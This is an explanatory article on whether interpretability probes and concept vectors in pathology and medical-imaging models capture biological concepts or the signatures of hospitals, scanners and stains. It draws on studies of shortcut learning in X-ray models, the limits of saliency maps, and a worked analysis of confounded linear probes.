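# Do interpretability probes find biological concepts or the signature of the hospital, scanner and stain?

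## How slides are made, and what a probe claims to find

Digital pathology is the study of diseased tissue using scanned images of microscope slides. Large neural networks now analyse these images. To find out what a network has learned, researchers often train a probe, which is a small classifier that uses the network's internal activations to predict a concept. A concept is a property that a person can name, such as tumour grade or the density of immune cells. When the probe predicts well, researchers commonly report that the network "represents" the concept.

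The same activations carry traces of where the slide came from. A site is the hospital or centre that supplied an image, together with its way of handling tissue, staining and scanning. The traces that identify a site are its site signature. Hospitals also treat different patients, so if one supplies mostly advanced cancers, a probe for advanced cancer can do well by detecting the shade of pink that hospital's stain produces. Judging whether this has happened takes some knowledge of the laboratory as well as the classifier.

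### From the operating theatre to the image file

*Emerging Advances to Transform Histopathology Using Virtual Staining*, a 2020 review, describes how slides are usually made. Laboratory staff fix the tissue, mostly in formalin, embed it in paraffin, cut it into sections 2 to 4 microns thick, then mount the sections on glass and stain them. They freeze some specimens instead, which causes artefacts of its own.

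Tissue decays until it is fixed, so the delay before fixation matters. For *Pre-Analytical Variables in Digestive Cancer Pathology* (2026), el Moutaoukkil, Chbani and colleagues left small cubes of tissue from four digestive organs at room temperature for between less than an hour and 96 hours before fixing them, and kept other cubes in fixative for between a day and a week. Delays beyond 24 hours swelled the cells and disordered the tissue. Overlong fixation smudged the nuclei, and after a week all four tumour fragments had the lowest score for nuclear detail. The study had only four fragments per time point, all from one Moroccan hospital that adds saffron to the standard stain, and few specimens in ordinary practice wait four days, so it cannot establish how large the effect usually is. But tumour deteriorated faster than normal tissue during the delay, so slow transport could alter the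 contrast that a tumour probe depends on.

Cutting leaves a subtler trace because laboratories choose their own section thickness, in practice between 2 and 5 microns. In *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features*, Shah, Polónia and colleagues (2025) cut 16 thyroid specimens at eight thicknesses from 0.5 to 10 microns, using the same technician, cutting machine, staining batch and scanner throughout. Thicker sections were darker and more blurred. Their nuclei also measured darker and, up to 4 microns, larger. Nuclear brightness at 2 and 5 microns, both within the routine range, differed significantly from the 3-micron reference. Pathologists read large, dark nuclei as a warning sign, so a difference in section thickness between two laboratories can resemble a difference in grade.

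The standard stain combines haematoxylin, which turns nuclei blue-purple, with eosin, which turns the cytoplasm and the material between cells pink. The recipe, manufacturer and timing vary. In *Staining normalization in histopathology*, Khan, Härkönen and colleagues (2026) studied sections of skin, kidney and colon that a quality-assessment scheme had cut from the same blocks and sent to 66 laboratories in 11 countries to be stained as usual. One scanner digitised all the slides, so staining was the main difference between laboratories. Colour and intensity varied drastically. These differences could serve as a laboratory's signature only if they persisted over time, which the data cannot show because each laboratory returned a single slide.

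Scanners also affect how a slide looks. They differ in lens, depth of focus, colour profile and how much tissue one pixel covers. *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology*, a 2026 review, gives about 0.50 microns per pixel for one Leica model and 0.23 for one Hamamatsu model, so the same nucleus is roughly twice as many pixels wide on the Hamamatsu. *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging* (2020) reports that even different models from one company render colour differently. In *Hidden Variables in Deep Learning Digital Pathology* (2021), Schmitt, Maron and colleagues isolated the scanner's effect by digitising the same 54 melanoma slides on a Zeiss and a Hamamatsu machine and matching the resolution. A neural network told the two sets of images apart without error. When the group used slides from four institutions, all scanned on Zeiss equipment, the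 network still identified the institution almost every time. Slide preparation is the most likely reason, though the institutions also had different patients.

The last step is compression. *Evaluating JPEG2000 compression effects on prediction accuracy and storage efficiency* (2026) calculates that a square millimetre of tissue takes up to 48 megabytes uncompressed at high magnification. Most systems therefore store slides as JPEG or JPEG2000, formats that discard fine detail. The compression level often goes unrecorded, and without it an auditor cannot balance a dataset by compression. *Enhancing liver fibrosis measurement* (2026) pooled four patient cohorts, and the level was unknown for three of them.

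### How The Cancer Genome Atlas came together

Much of the evidence on site signatures comes from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection that two US agencies, the National Cancer Institute (NCI) and the National Human Genome Research Institute, began in 2006. NCI's *The Cancer Genome Atlas Program (TCGA)* reports over 20,000 tumour and matched normal samples from 33 cancer types. TCGA is primarily a genomics project, and its organisers took tissue from wherever they could get it. A federal contract abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes dozens of "tissue source sites" around the world, including clinics, universities and companies with stored specimens. The entry rules concerned the tissue's content, requiring at least 70% tumour nuclei and less than 30% dead tissue. From 2009 to 2015, a central facility at Nationwide Children's Hospital received and processed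 the shipments, but stored specimens had already been handled in their home laboratories.

Each sample's barcode identifies its source. According to an NCI guide, the second field is a code for the source site; 02, for instance, stands for brain tumour samples from the MD Anderson cancer centre. Each code represents a combination of hospital and tumour study, so one hospital can have several codes, and grouping slides by hospital requires merging them first.

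Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, compared patients between TCGA sites for six cancer types. Cancer stage varied by site in all six. In breast cancer, age, ancestry, hormone receptor status, TP53 mutation and the share of patients whose disease progressed within three years also varied. Most patients progressed in that time at only two of the larger sites. The University of Chicago was the only breast cancer site where most patients were of African ancestry. Hospitals serve different neighbourhoods, so their patients differ, and some of the biology differs too. A site signature therefore partly reflects real differences between patients, as well as artefacts of processing.

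Artefacts cannot always be separated from biology. *How to learn with intentional mistakes*, a 2022 study of poor tissue quality, compared two TCGA sites that supplied ovarian cancers. One had better slides and younger patients who lived longer. The paper notes that ovarian tissue gains collagen and loses elastin with age, which changes how it cuts and may cause cracks and uneven sections. If this is right, a crack is an artefact that carries information about the patient's age and, through age, about survival.

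### Embeddings, probes and concept vectors

A slide image can measure 100,000 pixels on each side, too large for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into small square patches, or tiles. *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Molecular Tumor Biomarkers from H&E* (Couture, 2022) reviews a common set-up in which each patch then passes through a pretrained network. Increasingly this network is a foundation model, a large image model that learns from very many images without task labels and whose output other researchers reuse for many tasks. It converts each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that often has a thousand or more entries. Patches that the model treats as similar get similar lists, and each patch can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

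Nothing in this procedure makes the model keep information about tissue and discard information about stain. Khan and colleagues ran their colon images through UNI-2, a pathology foundation model, and found that all eight recolouring methods they used substantially changed the images' embeddings. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) likewise notes that the features of current pathology models still encode the scanner or centre.

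Suppose a researcher wants to know whether such a model represents "tumour". A pathologist marks some patches as tumour and others as normal, and the researcher computes an embedding *h* for each. A linear probe multiplies every number in *h* by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = *w*·*h* + *b*

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until tumour patches tend to score high and normal ones low. The foundation model itself stays unchanged. Because *w* has one entry for each entry of *h*, it also defines a direction in the embedding space, and this direction is the concept vector for "tumour". Subtracting the average embedding of the normal patches from that of the tumour patches gives another. Either way the direction comes from the labelled examples, and it absorbs whatever separated the two groups of patches, stain included. (Sparse autoencoders, which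 split embeddings into components without labels, avoid this step but leave a person to decide what each component means.)

Couture explains that a pathologist usually cannot see which part of a tumour has a mutation, so the mutation label exists only for the patient as a whole. If a researcher copies that label to every tile, thousands of tiles share one label, one stain and one scanner, and the effective sample is much smaller than the number of tiles.

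### What the scores measure

Most studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. For example, four tumour patches and five normal ones make twenty pairs. If the tumour patch scores higher in seventeen pairs and lower in the other three, the AUROC is 0.85. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

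AUROC depends only on how a model ranks cases, so it does not change when all scores shift together. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models* reports that on rescanned slides the AUROC of pathology models stays largely stable while their probabilities move, so a fixed cut-off catches a different share of the positives. Howard and colleagues also warn that AUROC is not very informative when one class is rare. For example, if 10 of 1,000 tumours are mutated, a classifier that catches 8 of them and wrongly flags a tenth of the rest may have an AUROC of about 0.85, even though 99 of the 107 tumours it flags are false positives.

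Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each class. If 90% of samples are tumour, a classifier that labels every sample "tumour" has an accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. In one of Schmitt and colleagues' tests, a network classified melanoma slides by the patient's age. It was right about nearly all patients aged 48 or younger but put a quarter of those over 78 in the younger group, giving a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. For slide origin, balanced accuracy was 97.9%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four institutions.

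Balanced accuracy and AUROC don't show what a classifier relied on. In a hypothetical study of two hospitals with 100 patients each, 80 patients at the first and 20 at the second have high-grade tumours. A classifier that recognises only the hospital, and labels every patient at the first "high grade" and every patient at the second "low grade", would reach a balanced accuracy of 80% and an AUROC of 0.80 without using any information about grade from the tissue.

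### Site, label and image

In this example, the concept and the site both affect the image. High-grade tumour looks different from low-grade tumour, and the site influences the image at every step from the fixative to the file format. The site is also correlated with the label, because hospitals differ in whom they treat and in which specimens they passed on. A probe is trained only on the image's embedding and the label, so it can connect them through either the tissue or the site. This makes the site a confounder, a factor that varies together with the concept in the data and can be mistaken for it. A probe or model that relies on a confounder in place of the concept has taken a shortcut. Among patients of a single hospital, differences between hospitals can't provide this shortcut, but a change of scanner or stain halfway through the collection can reintroduce it.

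Howard and colleagues compared how much artefact and biology contribute to the signature, using breast cancer slides from a single contributor, the University of Pittsburgh. They had a network pick out 23 slides from 69. They varied how many of the 23 tumours lacked the oestrogen receptor, a biological difference that shows in the tissue, and how many of the 23 slides had an artificial colour shift of up to 5%. When all 23 had the shift, the network identified them with an AUROC of 1.00. As more of the slides were shifted, increasing the biological difference no longer steadily raised accuracy. They conclude that processing, more than patient mix, makes sites recognisable. A uniform artificial tint is probably easier to detect than the variation in a real laboratory, so the experiment is better evidence that stain can mask biology than that it usually does.

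### Decodable, specific, used

A good probe score can support three claims of very different strength, which are easily confused. The weakest is that the concept is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations. Showing this requires a good score on images the probe has not seen, and a baseline to compare it with. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method in language models, recommends baselines such as a probe on a network with random weights, because a classifier can extract a good deal even from random features. Another check is to train the probe on randomly shuffled labels; if it does well on those too, it is memorising. In pathology, this check misses probes that rely only on the hospital's signature. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to the hospital as well as to the tissue, so such a probe does badly on the shuffled labels, just as one that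 relies on tissue would, and passes the check. Decodability also depends on the dataset. Grade may be decodable in TCGA through its correlation with the site, yet not decodable at all in slides from a hospital outside TCGA.

Calling a concept vector "the tumour direction" implies that it represents tumour and nothing else. Even perfect performance on mixed data cannot establish this. It has to be tested by varying either the tumour or the processing while holding the other fixed. Among patches from one hospital, processed in the same way, a patch's score along the direction should rise with tumour. The score should not change when the same tissue is prepared with a second stain or imaged on a second scanner. If the direction also separates patients with the same diagnosis by hospital, it represents at best a mixture of tumour and hospital.

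The strongest claim is that the model uses the concept to produce its output. Belinkov's central objection to probing is that the probe and the network are trained separately, so a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. In one experiment he reviews, researchers trained a network on data in which a property never varied, so the property could not help with the task, but a probe could still learn to predict it. To show that a network uses information, researchers must change or remove it inside the network and measure the effect on the output. Results so far are mixed. One group used a probe to alter a language model's activations and improved its grammar on test sentences, while another removed properties that probes could predict very well and often saw little loss in performance.

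A claim that a foundation model "uses" a concept has to refer to a particular classifier that takes the model's embedding as input, because the model itself doesn't output a diagnosis. Interventions are also hard to interpret when a concept vector mixes tumour with stain. If removing the vector changes the diagnosis, the classifier relied on something in the mixture, but the experiment does not show which part. Activation patching, which copies activations from one image's run into another's, has the same problem whenever the two images come from different hospitals.

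## Medical imaging models that read the hospital or the equipment

X-rays involve no stain, but they also carry signatures of the site where they were taken. Machines from different manufacturers process images differently, and the small markers that technicians place in the corner of the frame to show left or right vary in style between hospitals. Between 2018 and 2024, several groups measured how much the performance of apparently successful X-ray models depended on such differences.

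### Pneumonia and the hospital system

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested the networks on new images from both hospitals and on a third collection from Indiana. The three collections held 158,323 images. The site affected the labels as well as the images. About 34% of Mount Sinai's images were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. The group suggests two reasons: most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and the software that derived labels from Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia even where the radiologist had only raised it as a possibility.

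A network trained on both hospitals reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also scored much lower within each hospital, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The combined score was higher because AUROC compares every pneumonia image with every healthy one, including those from the other hospital. Judging by the sizes of the two collections, in nearly three-quarters of these pairs the pneumonia image came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, so knowing the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. Ranking images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUROC of 0.861. Any audit with labels from several sites can include this calculation, which needs no images and takes a few minutes.

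The drop in Indiana is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 39 images there showed pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.745 to 0.885. The pooled network also scored at least as well in Indiana as networks trained only on images from NIH (0.725) or Mount Sinai (0.756). There is no sign that pooling lowered the external score, although it inflated the internal one.

A second experiment isolated the effect of the imbalance. The group assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, but the rates differed between the two hospitals.

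| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the internal and external scores agreed. As the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, the network's internal score rose but its Indiana score did not. The Indiana intervals are again wide, so the table is better evidence for a gap between the internal and Indiana scores than for a decline in the Indiana scores.

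A separate network for recognising the hospital misclassified only 14 of 30,450 test images from NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal markers helped, but the network could still have identified the hospital if they had been cropped out. When NIH images were divided into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

Restricting the data to one hospital would not have been safe either. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). The researchers found out why the network could do this only by looking through the images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

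### Hip fractures and a balanced test set

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used a design very close to a linear probe. They passed 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai through a network pretrained on everyday photographs, reduced each embedding of 2,048 numbers to its ten main components, and trained a logistic regression on those. It detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. The same method identified the scanner model with an AUROC of 1.00 and the manufacturer with 0.98, and did better than chance on all 19 patient and hospital variables tested. Hospital variables such as the scanner, the department and the urgency of the order predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89, better than the image did, and adding the image brought no improvement.

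To find out what the fracture score depended on, the group kept the 207 fracture images in the test set and changed only the images without fractures. For each fracture they picked the most similar unfractured case, using more and more variables to define "similar":

| How the group chose the unfractured images | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
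| Also similar scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last figure is indistinguishable from guessing (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). The fractures were the same throughout, so the drop cannot be explained by fractures that were harder to detect. This model would have passed an audit that balanced only age and sex, as many audits do.

However, the design gave the model little chance of detecting a fracture. The group shrank each X-ray to 299 pixels across, and the ten components kept only 68% of the variation in the embeddings. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. The result therefore applies to this classifier, and fracture may well have been decodable from the full embedding or a sharper image. Badgeley and colleagues also retested an Australian hip fracture model by Gale and colleagues on a balanced test set, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99.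 That model used 1,024-pixel images cropped to the hip joint, and it was trained on more images, a larger share of which showed fractures. The test was also less strict, because the Australian data had fewer recorded variables to balance.

*SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical image embeddings, misreports the hip study as showing that scanner identity predicted fracture labels with perfect accuracy. The perfect score was for recognising the scanner from the image. The toolkit's broader warning is sound and applies directly to pathology. When many groups build on one foundation model, a shortcut in its embeddings can spread to all their tasks.

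### COVID-19 and the source of the images

In the first months of the pandemic, many groups trained models on COVID-19 X-rays from one source and comparison images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore also separated the classes. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* points out that most of the published studies took their comparison images from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five, so a network could succeed by distinguishing children from adults.

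DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced a typical set-up for training networks, with 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. The networks lost half of their performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Performance also dropped sharply when networks were trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first set, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. The gap did not narrow with simpler networks, or when the Spanish positives were restricted to images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so overly complex networks and milder disease in Spain were unlikely explanations.

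The group then looked for the specific shortcuts, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*. They used saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by its estimated influence on the model's output. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers, arrows from the published figures and the edges of the image. The group also trained networks to redraw negative images as positive and positive ones as negative. The networks changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but also frequently added or removed markers.

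Both methods only suggest which features a model might use, so DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers directly. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image and compared the effect with swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. The marker from the positive image raised the model's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Those figures come from a single pair of images, but the comparison with random patches shows that the size of the edit alone doesn't explain the effect.

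Later work starts with a list of possible shortcuts and tests for each one. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each respond to one image property, such as sharpness or contrast, to check whether that property alone can separate positive from negative cases. Sharpness and contrast each did so in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists had compiled, but neither did in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Those three datasets could still contain shortcuts that were not tested.

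### Knee X-rays and beer

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained small networks to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid refried beans and which avoid beer, neither of which the images should reveal. The networks obtained AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.73, which the researchers trace to several confounders in the images. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an account from the researchers' institution, mentions X-ray equipment and clinical site as confounders. It adds that attempts to remove such cues had little success because the networks picked up others. The networks could also learn the year an X-ray was taken.

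Some of the cues may have been anatomical. Drinking habits differ with sex and body weight, and a knee X-ray probably shows something of both, so the score of 0.73 does not measure how much the equipment contributed. The researchers warn that a model's ability to learn a variable "merely establishes potential" and does not show that the model uses that variable in another task (quoted in Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*).

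A real but medically irrelevant label makes a good control for a probe because, unlike shuffled labels, it keeps its link to the hospital. If a probe predicts such a label almost as well as it predicts tumour grade, the score for grade needs an explanation other than biology.

### Would an explanation have revealed the shortcut?

DeGrave and colleagues already had reason to be suspicious when they used saliency maps, but an auditor often has no idea what might be wrong with a model that scores well. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help in that situation.

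They planted shortcuts in sets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as contaminated if adding the signal to a clean image switched its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. They compared these networks with clean ones, which switched less than 10% of the time.

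Saliency maps highlighted a visible tag, but none of the saliency methods reliably exposed the blur. On tagged hand X-rays, maps from the contaminated networks had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical. But maps from clean networks, which did not rely on the tag, also resembled it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal map. A highlighted marker is therefore weak evidence that a model uses it, which is why the swapping experiment on the COVID-19 images matters.

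The group also simulated a user who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. They conclude that saliency maps give no warning in this case, but their results are less clear. For three of the four methods, maps from contaminated and clean hand X-ray networks had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb, so the maps did change. But the change might not have helped a user, because nothing in it would point to a tag that was not in the image, and an auditor seldom has a clean copy of the model for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. It also compares contaminated with clean models, so it is more relevant to whether explanations contain the information than to whether a person would notice it.

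The most relevant results for probes come from Adebayo and colleagues' tests of TCAV, a method that measures how a model's output responds when its activations move along a concept vector. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers had made a concept vector for them, but missed the blur even then. When they tested only ordinary clinical concepts, the contaminated and clean networks looked alike. Concept vectors for tumour, stroma and lymphocytes would likewise not reveal a scanner signal. Ranking the training images by their influence on a prediction helped only if the user began with an image that contained the signal.

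Finally, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. About half had trained a model before. Without explanations, the median rating for a contaminated model was 4. Among people who were not warned about possible shortcuts, it fell to 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. Only people who were warned and saw TCAV results rejected the model, with a median of 2. Radiologists judging X-rays might notice more, but the tag and stripes in this study were much more conspicuous than most site signatures.

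### When explanations did find something new

Three years earlier, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used heatmaps, a form of saliency map, to find a shortcut that nobody had planted. An image classifier recognised horses largely by a source tag in the lower left corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs in a well-known benchmark. Cutting out the tag weakened the horse prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from car to horse.

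Their second discovery is more relevant to an auditor who doesn't already suspect a particular artifact. The group computed heatmaps for all images of a class and used an algorithm to cluster them, a procedure they call spectral relevance analysis. For one cluster of aeroplane images, the network relied on the padding that software had added to make the pictures square, and changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

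Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended the procedure to larger collections, including a dataset of skin lesions. They accept much of the criticism of explanations, writing that concept methods can measure only what the user thought of beforehand and that success with single heatmaps depends on the examiner's perception and knowledge. They therefore first use clustering to find a suspect feature, then use a concept vector to check the model's sensitivity to it and to remove its influence.

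The two lines of work differ in what the examiner could see. In the horse and aeroplane images, the artefact was in the pictures examined, had a definite location, and recurred often enough to form a cluster. Adebayo and colleagues left the signal out of the images in one test and spread it over the background in another. A stain's tint covers the whole slide, much like their blur, and the traces that let Zech and colleagues' network recognise NIH from most regions of an X-ray would also be widespread. Heatmaps are more promising for pen marks or scanner borders, which are localised.

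A heatmap can mislead even when it highlights the right region. *Mask of Truth*, a 2025 study, covered different parts of medical images and measured how well networks still performed. It found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. The scores for detecting glaucoma in eye photographs showed no such evidence, but the explanations showed that a network can focus on the correct region without using the correct feature. In pathology, a heatmap that highlights tumour cells could equally reflect their shape or how darkly a particular laboratory stains them.

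### How the shortcuts came to light

Researchers detected all four X-ray shortcuts through their choice of data or target, not through an explanation of the model. The pneumonia and COVID-19 groups had data from other hospitals, the hip fracture group had a balanced test set, and the knee study had a target so implausible that success was suspicious. Saliency maps then helped identify the cause in the COVID-19 images, and editing the images confirmed it. Newer tools such as *RoentMod* (2026) make such edits easier by generating modified chest X-rays that researchers can use to find and correct a model's shortcuts.

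Testing a model on data from other hospitals can miss a shortcut that also exists in that data. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, and the networks still worked at new hospitals. A COVID-19 model could rely on either feature and keep its score wherever that feature had the same correlation with the disease. Balancing a test set requires records of the variables to be balanced, and Badgeley and colleagues noted that the largest public radiology datasets lacked information about scanners and hospital procedures.

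Someone auditing a pathology model can at least list possible confounders in advance, from the delay before fixation to file compression. TCGA's barcodes identify the source site, so an auditor can test for its influence even when nobody recorded the other factors.

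## How a linear probe comes to read the site instead of the concept

The hip fracture classifier that failed on a balanced test set was a logistic regression on ten numbers, so even a simple classifier can exploit differences in hospital equipment. A linear probe has the same weakness. If the site is correlated with the concept and visible in the embedding, the probe that fits the data best gives the site some weight.

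### One coordinate for the concept, one for the site

Suppose two hospitals each supply half of a collection, and half of all the slides show high-grade tumour. Let *y* be +1 for high grade and -1 for low grade, and let *s* be +1 for hospital A and -1 for hospital B. The correlation between them is *r*, so grade and hospital "agree" (both +1 or both -1) in a share (1 + *r*)/2 of the slides. The embedding has only two numbers:

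*h*₁ = *a*·*y* + noise

*h*₂ = *b*·*s* + noise

Here *a* is how strongly the model encodes grade, and *b* is how strongly it encodes the site. The two noise terms are independent, and each has variance 1.

*h*₂ helps to predict grade, even though nothing about the tumour enters it, because most high-grade slides come from hospital A. Its average is *b*·*r* among high-grade slides and -*b*·*r* among low-grade ones. Among slides of the same grade, *h*₂ varies because of the noise, and the mix of hospitals adds *b*²(1 - *r*²) to its variance.

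A probe fitted by least squares weights each coordinate by the shift in its average between the classes, divided by its variance within a class. (This simple rule holds here because the two coordinates are uncorrelated among slides of the same grade.) The weight on *h*₁ is therefore proportional to *a*, and the weight on *h*₂ to *b*·*r* / (1 + *b*²(1 - *r*²)). Dividing the second by the first gives

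site weight / concept weight = *b*·*r* / (*a*·(1 + *b*²(1 - *r*²)))

The ratio is zero only if the site leaves no trace in the embedding or has no correlation with grade.

With *a* = 1, *b* = 3 and *r* = 0.8, the ratio is 2.4/4.24, or 0.57, and the probe's score is *h*₁ + 0.57·*h*₂. The grade feature, *h*₁, has the larger weight, but switching the hospital moves the score 1.7 times as far as switching the grade, because *h*₂ differs three times as much between hospitals as *h*₁ does between grades.

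The probe gives high-grade slides an average score of 2.70 if they come from hospital A and -0.70 if they come from hospital B, with a standard deviation of 1.15 in both cases. It therefore classifies 99% of hospital A's high-grade slides correctly but only 27% of hospital B's. For low-grade slides, the two percentages are swapped. Overall accuracy is about 92% because 90% of the collection consists of high-grade slides from hospital A and low-grade slides from hospital B. It falls to about 63% on a test set where each hospital supplies equal numbers of both grades. A probe that used only *h*₁ would reach 84% on either set of slides.

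On the original mix, then, the confounded probe beats the clean one by eight points. Even a classifier that recognised the hospital and ignored grade altogether would reach 90%. The result depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation *r* | Slides where grade and hospital agree | Site weight / concept weight | Accuracy on the same mix | Accuracy with balanced sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 84% | 84% |
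| 0.6 | 80% | 0.27 | 88% | 77% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.57 | 92% | 63% |
| 0.95 | 97.5% | 1.52 | 97% | 51% |

Most researchers fit probes by logistic regression, which is less sensitive to extreme scores than least squares. With *r* = 0.8, it gives a ratio of about 0.34. Accuracy is again 92% on the same mix, and 73% with balanced sites. The fitting method therefore changes the size of the problem but barely changes accuracy on the same mix.

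The strength of the concept matters at least as much. If the model encoded grade as strongly as the site (*a* = 3), the least-squares probe would still give the site some weight, but it would classify more than 99% of a balanced test set correctly. Probes are therefore fairly safe for strongly encoded concepts, which may include the difference between tumour and normal tissue. The risk is greatest for subtle concepts such as a mutation, where the site can add a lot to a weak signal.

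### Why more slides from the same mix do not help

The formula contains no sample size because it describes a probe trained on unlimited data. With 200 slides, the fitted ratio would scatter around 0.57, and with 200,000 it would be very close to it. A larger test set from the same mix would confirm the 92% with a narrower confidence interval. Splitting the slides at random into training and test sets doesn't help either, because both sets contain the same correlation.

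Extra data helps only if it changes one of the quantities in the formula. Adding slides from hospitals with a different mix of grades could lower *r*, and so could giving more weight to high-grade slides from hospital B and low-grade slides from hospital A. A model that encoded grade more clearly would raise *a*. In his 2021 review, Belinkov noted that the effect of a probing dataset's size and composition had not been well studied. In this example, composition alone determines whether the probe works at both hospitals or mostly tells them apart.

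### When the concept alone would be enough

In the two-coordinate example, the site is useful because *h*₁ is noisy. But Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use the site even when the concept alone would allow perfect classification.

Their proof covers probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training examples. Support vector machines are designed to do this. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights approaches the same solution, under mild conditions, if a linear boundary can separate the training classes and training continues long enough. The proof assumes conditions that favour the probe: the concept and the other features occupy separate coordinates, and the concept's coordinates alone are enough to classify every training example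 correctly.

Only the examples nearest the boundary limit the margin. If another feature also separates those few examples correctly, adding a little of it to the score pushes them further from the boundary. This may bring other examples closer, but those were further away to begin with. The margin therefore grows, so the probe with the largest margin gives the other feature a nonzero weight.

Four slides are enough to see this. The first number in each pair is the grade coordinate and the second is the site coordinate:

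- borderline high grade, hospital A: (1, 1)
- clear high grade, hospital B: (3, -1)
- borderline low grade, hospital B: (-1, -1)
- clear low grade, hospital A: (-3, 1)

The grade coordinate alone classifies all four slides correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe that weights grade and site equally also classifies them correctly, but its margin is 1.41, so a maximum-margin method chooses it. A new borderline high-grade slide from hospital B, at (1, -1), then falls exactly on the boundary. Each hospital supplied one slide of each grade, so site had no overall correlation with grade, but the two were correlated among the borderline cases. Balancing the number of high-grade and low-grade slides from each hospital may therefore not be enough if one hospital's cases are harder to grade.

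The theorem proves that the weight is nonzero, but it could still be small. Kumar and colleagues support the theorem with experiments on synthetic data and text, not medical images. They also show that erasing a concept by projecting out the probe's direction can damage other information, because the direction contains more than the concept.

### Control tasks and what random labels can test

A probe might also memorise its training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, a language model that produces an embedding for each word in a sentence. Their probes assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb.

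For their control task, Hewitt and Liang assigned each distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a verb. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% on the real tags but 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. We therefore learn much less about ELMo from its high score. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered accuracy on the real tags.

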